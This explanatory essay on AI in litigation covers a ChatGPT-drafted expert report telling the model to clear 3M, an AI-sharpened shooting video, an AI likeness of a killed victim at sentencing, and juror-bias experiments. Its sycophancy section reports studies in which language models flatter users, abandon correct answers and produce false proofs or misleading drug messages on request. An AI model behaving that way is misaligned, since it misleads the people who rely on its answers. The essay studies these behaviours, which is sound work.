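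Accounts differ on how much of the final report came from ChatGPT. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* attributes an estimate of more than 80 percent to the plaintiffs. Koebler (2026), working from transcripts and discovery records, writes in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* that significant portions did. Irish Legal News reports that Autenrieth conceded on the stand that ChatGPT had created most of it, but stood by his credentials as an expert. The prompts are documents in the case, and nobody seems to dispute their wording. The exact share remains the plaintiffs' allegation, which the jury did not have to decide.

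3M tried to disqualify its own expert, and the plaintiffs then called him as their witness. In their opening statement, they had already played jurors a clip of his deposition that included questions about the "0%" prompt. A report 3M had commissioned for its defense became part of the plaintiffs' case.

On August 10, 2026, the jury found 3M partly responsible. *Jury Finds 3M Partially Responsible for Fatal 2020 Explosion, Awards $62.3M* (Casady, 2026) reports that jurors had sent the judge four notes saying they were hopelessly deadlocked, 9 to 3, one vote short of the ten needed for a verdict in a Texas civil case. *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), by the plaintiffs' law firm, Arnold & Itkin, gives a slightly lower total, awarded to 24 survivors, and puts 3M's share of the responsibility at 30 percent. 3M continues to deny responsibility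 and plans to appeal.

The earlier trials are a reason for caution about crediting the prompt with the verdict. Two juries had blamed 3M months before Autenrieth typed his request, awarding $37.9 million to five plaintiffs in June 2025 and more than $118 million to seven in November 2025. *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial* (Casady, 2026) reports that a third jury unanimously cleared 3M in May 2026 after less than five hours of deliberation. That jury accepted the position that the prompt told ChatGPT to defend. The position was respectable, and an engineer who examined the evidence with an open mind might have reached something close to it, which makes telling ChatGPT to defend it look worse.

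### Why a fixed answer produces argument

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given all the words before it. When the request already contains the conclusion, every later sentence has to fit a document that reaches that conclusion. Facts that favor 3M fit easily, but a faulty service record fits only if it is explained away, so the result is an argument.

Training adds to this because developers adjust a model toward the answers that people rate highly, and people like answers that do what they asked. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) showed that people also tend to like answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift toward the user's view when the user wants the truth. Autenrieth asked for a defense, so an obedient model would have written one even without sycophancy. Sycophancy matters when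 an expert tries to be fair but accidentally reveals who hired her.

In the crash between drivers A and B, an expert who asks a chatbot "What caused this collision?" leaves every answer open. An expert who writes "I am an expert for driver B. What caused this collision?" is still asking for the truth but reveals which answer they hope for, and a sycophantic model will lean toward it. An expert who writes "Show that driver A was entirely at fault" is asking the model to argue one side, as a lawyer does in a closing speech.

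In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues asked three leading chatbots mathematical and medical questions and then disputed the answers. The models shifted toward the user's position in 58 percent of cases, and in about 15 percent they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. In a 2026 *Science* study, Cheng and colleagues found that eleven models endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving someone.

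Two other experiments come closer to the Texas prompt, because in both, researchers asked models to support something false. For *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered competition problems so that the statement to be proved was untrue. GPT-5, the best model they tested, still produced a supposed proof 29 percent of the time. In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Chen and colleagues asked models to write messages urging people to take one drug instead of another, when both names referred to the same drug. Some models complied every time, although they could match the names correctly when asked. The models refused far more often when told that they could decline and should first recall the facts.

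These rates come from tasks with a known right answer, and the models tested are now old. Current systems may well refuse more false proofs, but that would probably help little with an expert report on an accident with several causes, because a report can be one-sided without containing anything false.

A likelihood ratio, as in the DNA cases, can show how strong such a report is as evidence. Suppose a careful engineer would clear a company in 90 of 100 cases where it was blameless and in 30 of 100 where it was not. Her report clearing the company is then three times as probable if the company is blameless, and it raises a 50 percent chance that the company is blameless to 75 percent. Suppose a chatbot told to show zero fault would clear it in all 100 of the blameless cases and in 97 of the others. The ratio is then about 1.03, which raises the same 50 percent chance to just under 51 percent,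 so the jury learns almost nothing about the company from the chatbot's conclusion, however well written it is.

An opponent can easily test for this by giving the same model the same documents and asking it to show that 3M was entirely at fault. If the model returns an equally confident report, the fact that it reached the first conclusion is not evidence for that conclusion. This is Roth's remedy of rerunning a machine with different inputs, and anyone with an account can apply it here. But the opponent needs the original prompt to show what the expert told the model to find.

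### The expert's duty to the court

Under Part 35 of the English Civil Procedure Rules, experts have a duty to help the court on matters within their expertise, and this duty overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them. The accompanying practice direction requires objective, unbiased opinions and forbids experts to assume the role of an advocate. Experts must consider all material facts, including those that might detract from their opinions, and must state in their report that they understand and have complied with their duty.

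A report built on Autenrieth's prompt could hardly meet those requirements, because "defending the standard of care" is an advocate's task and an instruction to find zero fault excludes facts that detract from the opinion.

The US federal rules contain no such sentence and rely instead on the oath, Rule 702 and disclosure. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 requires a hired expert to provide a report "prepared and signed" by the witness, with every opinion, the reasons for it, the facts or data the witness considered, and the fee. The official note to the rule allows lawyers to help write the report as long as it reflects the testimony the witness will give, so ghostwriting alone does not break the rule. An expert who reached the opinion herself and used a chatbot to polish the prose would probably satisfy it, but one who had to ask the chatbot what a photograph showed would have trouble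 complying.

English and American courts differ less in practice than in their rules. English parties also choose and pay their own experts, and signing a declaration of independence does not make an expert independent. But the English duty of independence lets a judge criticize testimony directly for being slanted. An American judge usually has to criticize it as unreliable, by finding that the expert ignored important data or applied no method.

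### Whether the other side may see the prompts

The Texas plaintiffs learned of the prompt only because the logs were disclosed. William Moye, one of their lawyers, told 404 Media that every lawyer should remember that the other side can subpoena an expert's prompts. Courts have not settled the issue as firmly as he suggests.

In federal civil cases, the dispute over disclosing an expert's chat log centers on two parts of Rule 26, both added in 2010. One protects drafts of the expert's report, in whatever form, and the other protects most communications between the expert and the party's lawyers. A chat log resembles a draft, because much of it consists of successive versions of the text. It does not fit the second protection, because a chatbot is not a lawyer, and the official note lets the other side ask about the expert's conversations with anyone else concerning the opinions, and about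 how the expert developed them. On that reading, the intermediate text might stay private, but the instruction "show how 3M is 0% at fault" would not, because it is how the expert arrived at the opinion. Separating the two in a 350-page log would be tedious, and some judges will prefer to order disclosure of all of it or none.

Swift reports that at least one American court has ruled that an expert's prompts are discoverable as part of the expert's methodology, and that the ruling is being challenged. Courts have reached different results on whether other people's chats are protected. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff, in New York, held in *United States v. Heppner* that no privilege covered a criminal defendant's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In On Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that in June Judge Grant Dorfman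 ruled that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations in anticipation of litigation can qualify as protected work product. Neither case settles the question for testifying experts, because an expert asks the jury to rely on the result, while a litigant who thinks through a case with a chatbot is preparing in private.

The best argument against disclosure is what happened before the 2010 amendment, when lawyers could often demand an expert's drafts and correspondence. Experts and lawyers put as little as possible in writing, and some parties paid for two sets of experts, one to talk to freely and one to testify. Swift similarly expects that if prompts must be disclosed, people will stop stating their aims in the chat, or will ask the model for five framings and pick one, which would leave no record of what they wanted.

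Swift is probably right about the most careful experts. But much of what disclosure would reveal has nothing to do with candor. The court in *Weber* needed the prompt to find out which calculation Copilot had performed, and an expert who hides that cannot claim to have checked the figure. An expert who starts asking neutral questions because the other side may read them has still improved the method.

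In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, consulted on requiring experts to identify and explain any AI they used, apart from administrative uses such as transcription. Part 35 already makes experts state the substance of their material instructions, but it is aimed at the instructions an expert receives. An expert would therefore have to disclose a solicitor's letter asking for "0% at fault" but not the same words typed into a chatbot. The proposed duty is close to the one Schopf announced for lawyers in *Weber*, but in Autenrieth's case "ChatGPT assisted with drafting" would be a true disclosure and would leave out the only part that mattered. A duty to keep the prompts and answers, and to hand them over on request, would be more useful. The answers need to be kept because a later query may return something else, and the company may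 have withdrawn the model by the time of trial.

Parties could act before the rules change. Plagiarism Today asks whether 3M's agreement with Autenrieth restricted AI, and argues that a client should settle an expert's use of it when hiring them. 3M had the most to lose from the logs, and apparently learned of them at the same time as its opponents.

### "Experts have always been hired to help one side"

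A defender of Autenrieth might say that the prompt only put into writing what everybody knows. 3M was paying $475 an hour and did not expect to be told that it was at fault. Lawyers choose experts whose views they can predict, help to write their reports and drop those who disappoint. Jurors hear about the fee and give the testimony less weight. Swift partly agrees. In his view, the public has always suspected that commissioned reports reach conclusions fixed in advance, and the logs only proved it in one case.

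There is good evidence that hired experts tend to favor the side that hires them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defense had. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to assign higher scores, and the effect was larger on the instrument that left more to the scorer's judgment.

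But those experts still had to read the files, and they leaned from a position based on what they read. The careful engineer from the earlier example, whose favorable report carries a ratio of 3, can show how much that matters. If the company consults up to three such engineers, working independently, and shows the jury only a favorable report, a blameless company finds one 99.9 percent of the time and a blameworthy one about 66 percent of the time, so the ratio drops to 1.5. With ten engineers it drops to 1.03, the same as for the chatbot told to find zero fault.

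The defense is right that partisan hiring weakens expert evidence and that enough of it would make the evidence worthless. Most hired experts have remained useful because each new opinion costs money and takes weeks, and because some engineers refuse to give the opinion a client wants. The draft that cleared 3M took seventeen minutes. A rule that treats relying on a chatbot as equivalent to hiring a partisan expert would give up the limits that made partisan hiring tolerable.

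Another problem with the defense is that an expert can't answer for reasoning she didn't do. Lawyers can press a partisan engineer on why she discounted a service record, and she will have a reason, perhaps a bad one. If ChatGPT discounted it, she can only guess at the reason or invent one afterward. 3M's lawyer could have made every point in the ChatGPT draft herself, and the expert's signature would have added only the appearance of an independent check.

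## Video altered or created by AI: a shooting clip and a dead victim's speech

Jurors can discount an expert's report once they learn how the expert wrote it, but video can be harder to discount because viewers feel they are watching the event or meeting the person themselves. In 2024 a Washington judge excluded a clip of a shooting that the defense had sharpened with AI. In 2026 an Arizona appeals court vacated a prison sentence because the sentencing judge had relied on an AI likeness of the dead victim. The people who presented the videos were open about using AI, so neither case involved the kind of deepfake that draft Rule 901(c) addresses.

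### Ten seconds outside a bar

In 2021, a confrontation outside the La Familia Sports Pub and Lounge in Des Moines, Washington, ended in gunfire that killed three people. Prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with murder. According to ZDNET's *In a first of its kind ruling*, Puloka said he was trying to calm an argument when someone shot at him, and that he fired back in self-defense and hit bystanders. A witness filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone and shared the clip on Snapchat. The unaltered clip was already in evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*.

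The defense also wanted to show jurors a sharper version. Its expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, had processed the clip with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program popular with filmmakers, and with the editing program Adobe Premiere Pro. According to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*, he enhanced seven videos. He described himself as a videographer and filmmaker. He had worked with video since 1993 but had no forensic training. He said he used AI because the original had low resolution and substantial motion blur.

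### How the software adds detail

A digital frame is a grid of pixels, each storing a color. A program that enlarges the frame has to fill in pixels that the camera never recorded. The simplest method, interpolation, uses a fixed formula, which might put a pixel with a brightness of 120 between pixels of 40 and 200. The enlarged picture looks soft, but it contains only blends of recorded values, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic.

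AI programs work differently. Developers typically shrink and blur sharp footage, then train a neural network to turn the degraded copy back into the original. The network learns which sharp details usually go with which blurry patterns. Given new footage, it draws the details that its training makes likely. If a smudge beside a hand resembles the blurred phones in the training footage, the network will tend to draw the edge of a phone.

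However, many different scenes can produce the same blur. Puloka's enhanced clip had about 16 times as many pixels as the original. If the program added them all by enlarging frames, each recorded pixel became a block of 16, four across and four down. Suppose one recorded pixel had a brightness of 100. A block of sixteen pixels at 100 has that average, but so does a block with twelve pixels at 120 and a column of four at 40, which would look like a thin dark line. Both blocks fit the recorded pixel equally well, and in footage of a shooting the line might be the barrel of a gun. The network uses neighboring pixels and frames to help select a block, but the detail it adds looks as sharp as the rest of the image.

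Such programs can also raise the frame rate. A phone that films 30 frames a second records one every 33 milliseconds, and software that doubles the rate has to generate every other frame. If a case depends on who raised a gun first, a generated frame could show an arm in a position it never reached.

### Why the judge excluded the sharper clip

Grant Fredericks, a forensic video analyst, testified for the prosecution that the program had created false detail. The defense said the enhanced clip was faithful to the original and, according to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024), called the criticism overblown. Forensic analysts who agreed with the prosecution warned of an "illusion of clarity."

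The experts disagreed partly because they judged the picture by different standards. A filmmaker wants it to look right and resemble its source, while a forensic analyst wants to know whether each detail was in front of the camera. An analyst should not be satisfied if the software restored a face without its scar, even though a filmmaker might be.

Washington courts use the *Frye* test of general acceptance among the relevant specialists. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* reports that Judge Leroy McCullough took these to be forensic video analysts, so the program's popularity in cinematography did not help the defense. He also applied the state's versions of Rules 702 and 403. Expert Witness Profiler's *Washington Court Rules against Admitting AI-Enhanced Video as Evidence* (2024) lists his objections: forensic video analysts had not peer reviewed the method, could not reproduce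 its results and did not generally accept it. He wrote that it used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown."

McCullough also feared "a muddling of eyewitness testimony." A witness who has watched a sharpened clip may start to remember its details, and jurors may trust the clip over a witness who remembers something else. In the terms used for the crash evidence, the phone's clip was a reading and the sharpened version was an inference that looked like one. A likelihood ratio, by contrast, looks like a calculation, which prompts jurors to ask about its assumptions.

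Racherbaeumer's side made one good argument, that the original video had been processed too. A phone compresses video as it films, storing many frames only as changes from their neighbors, and Snapchat may compress the file again. So some of what jurors saw in the original was also reconstructed. But the phone processed the clip before anyone had a stake in the result, whereas the defense chose the sharpening program afterward, for trial.

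The defense could have answered the judge's main objections with the kind of testing that supports DNA software. An analyst could film staged scuffles with a phone and a much better camera side by side, sharpen the phone footage, and count its errors against the better footage. The staged clips would need to match the real one in distance, light and blur. If the program drew an object in an empty hand in 6 of 200 clips, jurors would know that it did so 3 percent of the time. Without such a test, jurors could only guess which details to believe.

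### Enhanced images in other courts

McCullough's ruling fits an older distinction in Washington law. In *State v. Hayden* (1998), a state appeals court approved digitally enhanced photographs of bloody handprints on a bed sheet. The examiner had filtered out background such as the fabric's pattern. He contrasted this with restoration, which adds material according to someone's idea of how the picture should look. By that standard, Topaz's changes to Puloka's clip were restoration.

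Connecticut's Supreme Court focused instead on the witness. In *State v. Swinton* (2004), it approved an enhanced photograph of a bite mark because an analyst could explain how the program worked. It disapproved of Adobe Photoshop overlays that the prosecution had presented through a dentist who could not explain the software. Racherbaeumer would have struggled to meet this standard too, because he did not know what footage the developers had used to train the Topaz models.

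At Kyle Rittenhouse's murder trial in Wisconsin in 2021, the defense objected to prosecutors zooming in on a video with an iPad, arguing that the tablet might add to the picture. The judge told the prosecutors to show that it did not, and they played the clip without zooming. They later persuaded him to admit enlargements that the state crime laboratory had made by interpolation, a method that adds pixels.

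*Puloka* binds no other court, and few courts have ruled on AI-enhanced video since. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*, published in December 2025, still presents it as the first major decision on the subject. Newman (2024), in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the ruling but expected courts to accept similar technology eventually. They are probably right. McCullough objected to a particular program on a particular record, and a developer could meet most of those objections by publishing error rates and letting forensic analysts examine the method.

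### A speech for Christopher Pelkey

On November 13, 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas and Christopher Pelkey stopped at the same red light in Arizona. The Copper Courier recounts that Pelkey got out of his truck and walked toward Horcasitas's car, and Horcasitas shot him. The first jury's guilty verdicts did not stand because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. In 2025 a second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defense and convicted him of manslaughter.

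Judge Todd Lang held the sentencing hearing on May 1, 2025. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports that ten people spoke before Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video. After struggling to write her own statement, she had started writing what she thought her brother would say. ISPR's *Family creates AI video to depict Arizona man addressing his killer* (2025) reports that she was not ready to forgive Horcasitas but felt her brother would have been more understanding.

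Wales's husband made the video, which combined an AI image of Pelkey with a clone of his voice. Notebookcheck lists AI scripting tools among the software they used, but Wales says she wrote the words. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) quotes her at length, and she was open about wanting to sway Lang.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the video from the appeals court's opinion. The likeness introduced itself as a "version" of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile, and genuine footage of him followed. In Wales's script, the likeness told the court that the video was "a true representation" of who Pelkey was, and "not how the courtroom portrayed" him. It told Horcasitas that he and Pelkey could have been friends in another life, and added, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." It also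 showed a photograph that the real Pelkey had taken with a filter that aged his face, and talked about how he would have looked as an old man.

Lang responded, "I loved that AI." He called the forgiveness "genuine" and said it reflected the character he had heard about that day. Pelkey's family had asked for the maximum sentence, and Lang said of Pelkey, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence."

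He then imposed 10.5 years for manslaughter, the standard term, which was also the longest available because prosecutors had alleged no aggravating factors. They had asked for nine years and the defense for seven. Lang remarked that his sentence was more than the state wanted, but this is true only of the manslaughter charge. Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* reports that he let a shorter term for endangerment run at the same time, while prosecutors had wanted Horcasitas to serve the terms one after the other, so the total was less than they had requested.

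### What victims may say at sentencing

A victim impact statement tells the court how a crime has affected the people it harmed. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the US Supreme Court allowed such statements even when a jury is deciding whether to impose a death sentence, because a jury may consider who the victim was and what the family lost. But the Court said that due process still forbids material so prejudicial that it makes the proceeding fundamentally unfair.

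Arizona's constitution gives victims, including the relatives of someone killed, the right to be heard at sentencing. Under a state statute, they do not speak as witnesses, do not have to show their statements to either side beforehand, and cannot be cross-examined. The prosecution and defense may then explain, support or deny what a victim said. The family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, told the Associated Press that victims may use any digital format. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes the state's chief justice, Ann Timmer, as saying that impact statements may be emotional.

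The ordinary rules of evidence do not govern these sentencing hearings, so Lang did not have to apply the tests McCullough used. A judge must still rely on reliable information, and a defendant has a due process right not to be sentenced on false assumptions.

These rules help explain why nobody stopped the video. Gattuso herself learned of it only the night before. *Murder victim 'speaks' beyond the grave in AI generated video at sentencing* (Pereira, 2025) reports that the defense lawyer, Jason Lamm, had no advance notice and thought it showed a "kinder, more gentle" Pelkey. He did not object at the hearing. The right to deny a victim's statement is of little use to a lawyer who first sees it in court, has no time to prepare an answer, and would have to object to a dead man's message of forgiveness in front of his family.

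### The decision in State v. Horcasitas

On September 30, 2026, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals affirmed the conviction, vacated the manslaughter sentence and ordered a new sentencing hearing. The video could not have affected the verdict, because Wales made it after the trial and no juror saw it.

Since Lamm had not objected, Horcasitas had to show fundamental error, meaning a mistake serious enough to deny him a fair proceeding, and the panel found that he had. It compared the video with sentencing evidence from *State v. Rose*, a 2013 Arizona Supreme Court decision on the murder of a police officer. That evidence included photographs of the officer's children at his grave, which came close to the limit but recorded a real moment. The panel wrote that the AI video "does not reflect actual events." It presented Wales's idea of her brother's thoughts as if he were expressing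 them himself, and so "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes and what the victim said. Because the video also presented the likeness as a true representation of Pelkey, the panel wrote, "No disclaimer could cure that error." The panel found the genuine footage acceptable.

The state had argued that the video could be trusted because Wales was close to Pelkey, her brother, and believed he would have said these things. The script was also consistent with a statement Pelkey had written, which his brother read at the hearing. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos shown at sentencing.

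The appeal to Pelkey's own writing is the best of these arguments, but it mainly shows that the court didn't need the likeness, because Lang could hear what Pelkey had actually written. If the script resembled that writing, Wales evidently knew her brother well, but he could not have written in advance that he forgave the man who would shoot him. Wales was credited with the video, as the makers of documentaries and slideshows are, but those don't usually include invented speech by their subjects.

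It is harder to see how a message of forgiveness hurt Horcasitas. The more generous Pelkey seemed, the worse his death may have seemed. A gentle Pelkey may also have made Horcasitas's account of a threatening stranger less believable, weakening any plea for leniency. Lang might have imposed the same term without the video. The family wanted the maximum, and CBS News reported in 2025 that relatives and friends had sent Lang nearly 50 letters echoing the video's message. Wales says that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, though the passage quoted in the opinion refers to it several times. The panel said it could not tell precisely how the video affected the sentence, but wrote, "there is no question it played a role."

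Lang's candor about the video decided the appeal. Appeals courts normally presume that a trial judge ignores improper material, so the same sentence would have been very hard to reverse if he had not commented on the video. Sentencing judges may now say less about what moved them, which would make such errors harder to find.

### The same words from the sister

Wales could lawfully have read her script aloud, but she would have had to introduce "I believe in forgiveness" as something her brother would say, because by her own account she had not forgiven Horcasitas. Lang would then have heard a sister's opinion of her brother, and could have considered how well she knew him and whether grief had softened her memory.

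The likeness removed that step. When Lang observed that he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum, he drew a conclusion from the omission, which makes sense only if Pelkey was speaking. Wales wrote the script, so the omission was her choice and not independent evidence of what her brother wanted.

The technology also added no evidence that Pelkey would have forgiven his killer. If Wales had written a demand for the longest possible sentence, the AI likeness would have delivered it just as convincingly. Once the script is known, the likeness is equally probable whether or not Pelkey was forgiving, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The report that ChatGPT wrote to clear 3M had nearly the same weakness. Wales's script was some evidence of Pelkey's views because she knew her brother, but it would have been equally good evidence on paper.

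The family's best answer is that an impact statement is not meant to prove a disputed fact. Wales told Gault how hard it is to convey 37 years of life in a two-hour hearing to people who never met the person, and said that families should have every opportunity to try. A video with the victim's face and voice does that better than a typed page. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that Gary Marchant, a law professor on the Arizona Supreme Court's AI committee, initially thought the video's value outweighed its prejudicial effect, though he could imagine such a video being very prejudicial in other cases.

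This argument justifies showing Pelkey's face and playing his voice, and the panel let the family do both with real footage. It does not justify having him give an opinion on his killer or comment on how "the courtroom portrayed" him. That comment was an argument against the trial evidence, made on behalf of a man whom nobody could question.

Wales compares the video to photography, which she says took about fifteen years and five landmark cases to gain acceptance. But courts commonly accept a photograph because a witness can testify that it shows what they saw, and no witness can confirm that Pelkey would have spoken the words in the video.

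Gault reported in October that the court had set no firm date for the new hearing. Lang will preside again, and Wales is prepared to read the script herself. No petition for review by the Arizona Supreme Court has been reported. Although the judge, the crime and the words will be the same, the hearing will be a poor test of what the likeness added, because Lang has already seen the video. If he imposes 10.5 years again, the video may have made no difference to the sentence, or his memory of it may still be influencing him.

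### Why disclosure did not help

Everyone in both courtrooms knew that AI had been used. In *Puloka*, jurors who were told that software had sharpened the clip would have known that some of the picture was invented, but not which part. The defense could have reduced that problem by playing the original and sharpened clips side by side, marking the areas that the program changed most, and giving jurors an error rate from tests on similar footage.

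More information would not have helped Lang, because the video began by explaining that it was artificial and he still responded as though Pelkey had forgiven Horcasitas in person. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, identifies the problem as attribution. The family can solve it only by changing the speaker, as Wales now plans to do.

The two courts could be strict because each had an alternative to the AI version. Puloka's jurors could watch the original clip, which Fredericks considered usable, and Lang could watch real footage of Pelkey and listen to his sister. A judge will find it harder to exclude an enhanced clip when the original is too dark to show anything, but in that case the software must also invent the most detail, because it has so little to work from.

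## Experiments on how wording and format sway jurors and judges

The Arizona appeals court could not tell how much the AI likeness of Christopher Pelkey influenced the judge, because the judge sentenced the defendant only once, after seeing it. Experiments provide the missing comparison by using two versions of a case that differ in a single feature. Researchers give each version to a randomly chosen half of a group of judges or mock jurors (volunteers who read or watch a case and reach a verdict). If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to that feature.

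Arguments about AI in court often fail to separate three such features. In the crash between drivers A and B, jurors may believe "52 mph" from a device recording but doubt the same figure from a bystander, which is an effect of the source. They may be more alarmed by "30 percent over the limit" than by "12 mph over," which is an effect of the number's form. Or they may blame A because nobody mentioned the stop sign, which is an effect of selecting the facts, and mentioning it late could have a similar effect through order. Each effect needs its own remedy. A validation study can justify trust in the recorder, but it can't make up for leaving out the stop sign.

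### Judges and a number that should not matter

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, gave short written cases to 167 federal magistrate judges, who handle pretrial matters and some trials. In one case, a delivery truck with faulty brakes hit an electrician, who lost the use of his legs. Some of the judges only stated what they would award him. The others first ruled on the company's motion to dismiss the suit on the ground that the damages did not exceed $75,000, the minimum for a federal case of this kind. The motion was hopeless, and almost all of them denied it. The judges who ruled on the motion awarded an average of $882,000, 29 percent less than the $1,249,000 average among those who had not seen it.

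Psychologists call this anchoring: people who have just considered a number give estimates closer to it, even if it tells them nothing.

The same judges read about an evenly balanced copyright suit for $200,000, in which a trial would cost each side $50,000. Some considered the plaintiff's choice between a trial worth $50,000 on average (half of $200,000, less costs) and a settlement offer of $60,000. Others considered the defendant's choice between a trial that would cost $150,000 on average and a settlement of $140,000. Settling was $10,000 better than the average trial result for either side, but about 40 percent of the judges thought the plaintiff should settle and only 25 percent thought the defendant should. The plaintiff was choosing between gains and the defendant between losses, and people take excessive risks to avoid a sure loss, as Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018) explain in *Gains,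 Losses, and Judges*. With roughly 80 judges on each side, a gap of 15 points is only slightly larger than chance could produce, so the anchoring result is stronger.

In *Heuristics and Biases in Bankruptcy Judges*, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2007) found both effects again among specialist judges, though a debtor's race or apology made no detectable difference. In later work on damages and sentences, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie found that judges who set a prison term in months chose shorter terms than judges who set it in years. Only the format differed, since 60 months and five years are the same sentence. In a summary of this research on The Volokh Conspiracy, the researchers advise against answering a bad anchor with a second number, because people tend to fix on one of the two. They are more hopeful about sentencing guidelines and meaningful reference points.

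In a real case, a judge sees more than a one-page summary, and medical bills, payroll records and awards in similar cases limit how far an irrelevant figure can shift an award. The $75,000 threshold was also unrelated to the electrician's losses, so any shift toward it was a mistake. A program's damages estimate, by contrast, may deserve some weight, so these experiments cannot show whether a judge who moves toward it has moved too far. The next section covers field data on judges who receive risk scores, which come closer to answering that question.

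### The same match in different words

Jurors can find the same DNA match more or less persuasive depending on how it is worded. The psychologist Jonathan Koehler (2001) described a match to mock jurors in different ways. Some read that the suspect would have a 0.1 percent chance of matching if he were not the source. Others read that 1 in 1,000 people in the city would also match. Both correspond to a likelihood ratio of 1,000, but the percentage was more persuasive. Koehler's explanation is that the second wording makes jurors think of other people who would match. In a city of a million, it implies a thousand other possible sources, while the percentage refers only to the suspect.

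Each wording invites a different mistake. The percentage invites the prosecutor's fallacy, in which jurors hear a 99.9 percent chance that the defendant is the source. The frequency invites jurors to treat him as one of a thousand equally likely people, even when an eyewitness has placed him at the scene. Koehler's explanation also implies that the choice of wording matters less when the figure is one in several billion, because other matching people are then hard to imagine. It should matter most for faint mixtures that produce modest ratios.

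William Thompson and Eryn Newman (2015) tested how people respond to likelihood ratios and other ways of stating the strength of a match. They had 541 people recruited online judge a case that included either a DNA match or a shoeprint match. An expert stated the strength of the match as the chance that a random person would match, as a likelihood ratio, or in words. With DNA, participants convicted more often on strong evidence than on weak evidence in all three formats. With a shoeprint, they did so only when they heard the chance of a random match. People seem to believe already that DNA is strong evidence, and an unfamiliar ratio seems to help them little when they have no such belief. They probably have no such belief about a new AI tool, so its evidence is probably more like the shoeprint.

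In an experiment by Kristy Martire and colleagues (2014), 404 participants read about a burglary trial in which an expert gave weak or strong evidence as a number, in words, in a table or on a visual scale. Numbers moved people's beliefs closest to what the expert intended, and words did worst. When the evidence was weak, some participants who read a verbal description took slight support for the prosecution as support for the defense. The recommended American scale attaches the phrase "limited support" to STRmix's ratio of 24 for the drug package. That ratio turns even odds into a probability of 96 percent, but a juror who hears only the phrase could underestimate the evidence or even count it for the other side.

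Wording sometimes has almost no effect on verdicts. Brandon Garrett and colleagues (2020) told mock jurors that a firearms examiner had linked bullets to the defendant's gun, and varied how confidently the examiner stated the link. The cautious versions produced about as many guilty verdicts as the bold ones, except when the examiner said only that the gun could not be excluded. In a second experiment, cross-examining the examiner did not consistently change verdicts. Courts have spent years negotiating the phrases firearms examiners may use, but these results suggest that jurors interpret most of them as saying the bullets matched the gun.

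These experiments compress trials into a few pages, and most participants decide alone. Real jurors deliberating after a long trial may correct one another's arithmetic, or one confident juror may persuade the others of a fallacy. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which formats people misread than of how many verdicts would change.

### Does the machine itself impress jurors?

To separate trust in AI from other influences, an experiment must give two groups the same conclusion in the same words, from a person in one group and from a program in the other. *Hypothetical Courtroom* (2026), a student project on trials of psychopathic defendants, examined the expert's use of AI, the expert's gender, and whether the expert showed brain images. Each participant read one of four versions of a case. Three features with two options each make eight combinations, so four versions cannot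 fully separate the effect of AI from the effects of the other two features.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tested jurors' attitudes to AI as a wrongdoer rather than as a source of evidence. The 199 American participants divided fault for an injury among the victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. A third of them gave the system some of the blame. The researchers then told participants that a machine is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Much of the blame moved to the user and the victim, so an accurate instruction about the machine could cost an injured person money.

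In the last stage, some participants learned of a rule that makes liability drop sharply at a certain level of victim fault. Under one common version, a victim who is 50 percent at fault recovers half of her losses, while a victim who is 51 percent at fault recovers nothing. A calculator showed what each division of fault would mean in dollars. Most participants did not change their findings, which is reassuring for courts that worry about jurors choosing findings to reach a dollar amount. The few who did tended to justify the change with a new argument or factual assumption unrelated to the rule, so their stated reasons would not have revealed its influence.

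### Warnings that lower trust in everything

The limiting instruction suggested in the draft note to Rule 707 is a general warning about AI output. New Jersey has a comparable instruction on eyewitnesses, which warns jurors about the weaknesses of memory and police line-ups. Athan Papailiou, David Yokum and Christopher Robertson (2015) tested it on 335 mock jurors, who watched a 35-minute murder trial. The identification was strong in half of the versions and weak in the rest, and jurors heard either the New Jersey instruction or a standard one.

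Jurors clearly listened to the warning, since the odds of a conviction were about two and a half times as high under the standard instruction as under the warning. But they discounted strong and weak identifications by about the same amount, so the warning made them more skeptical without making them better at telling the two apart.

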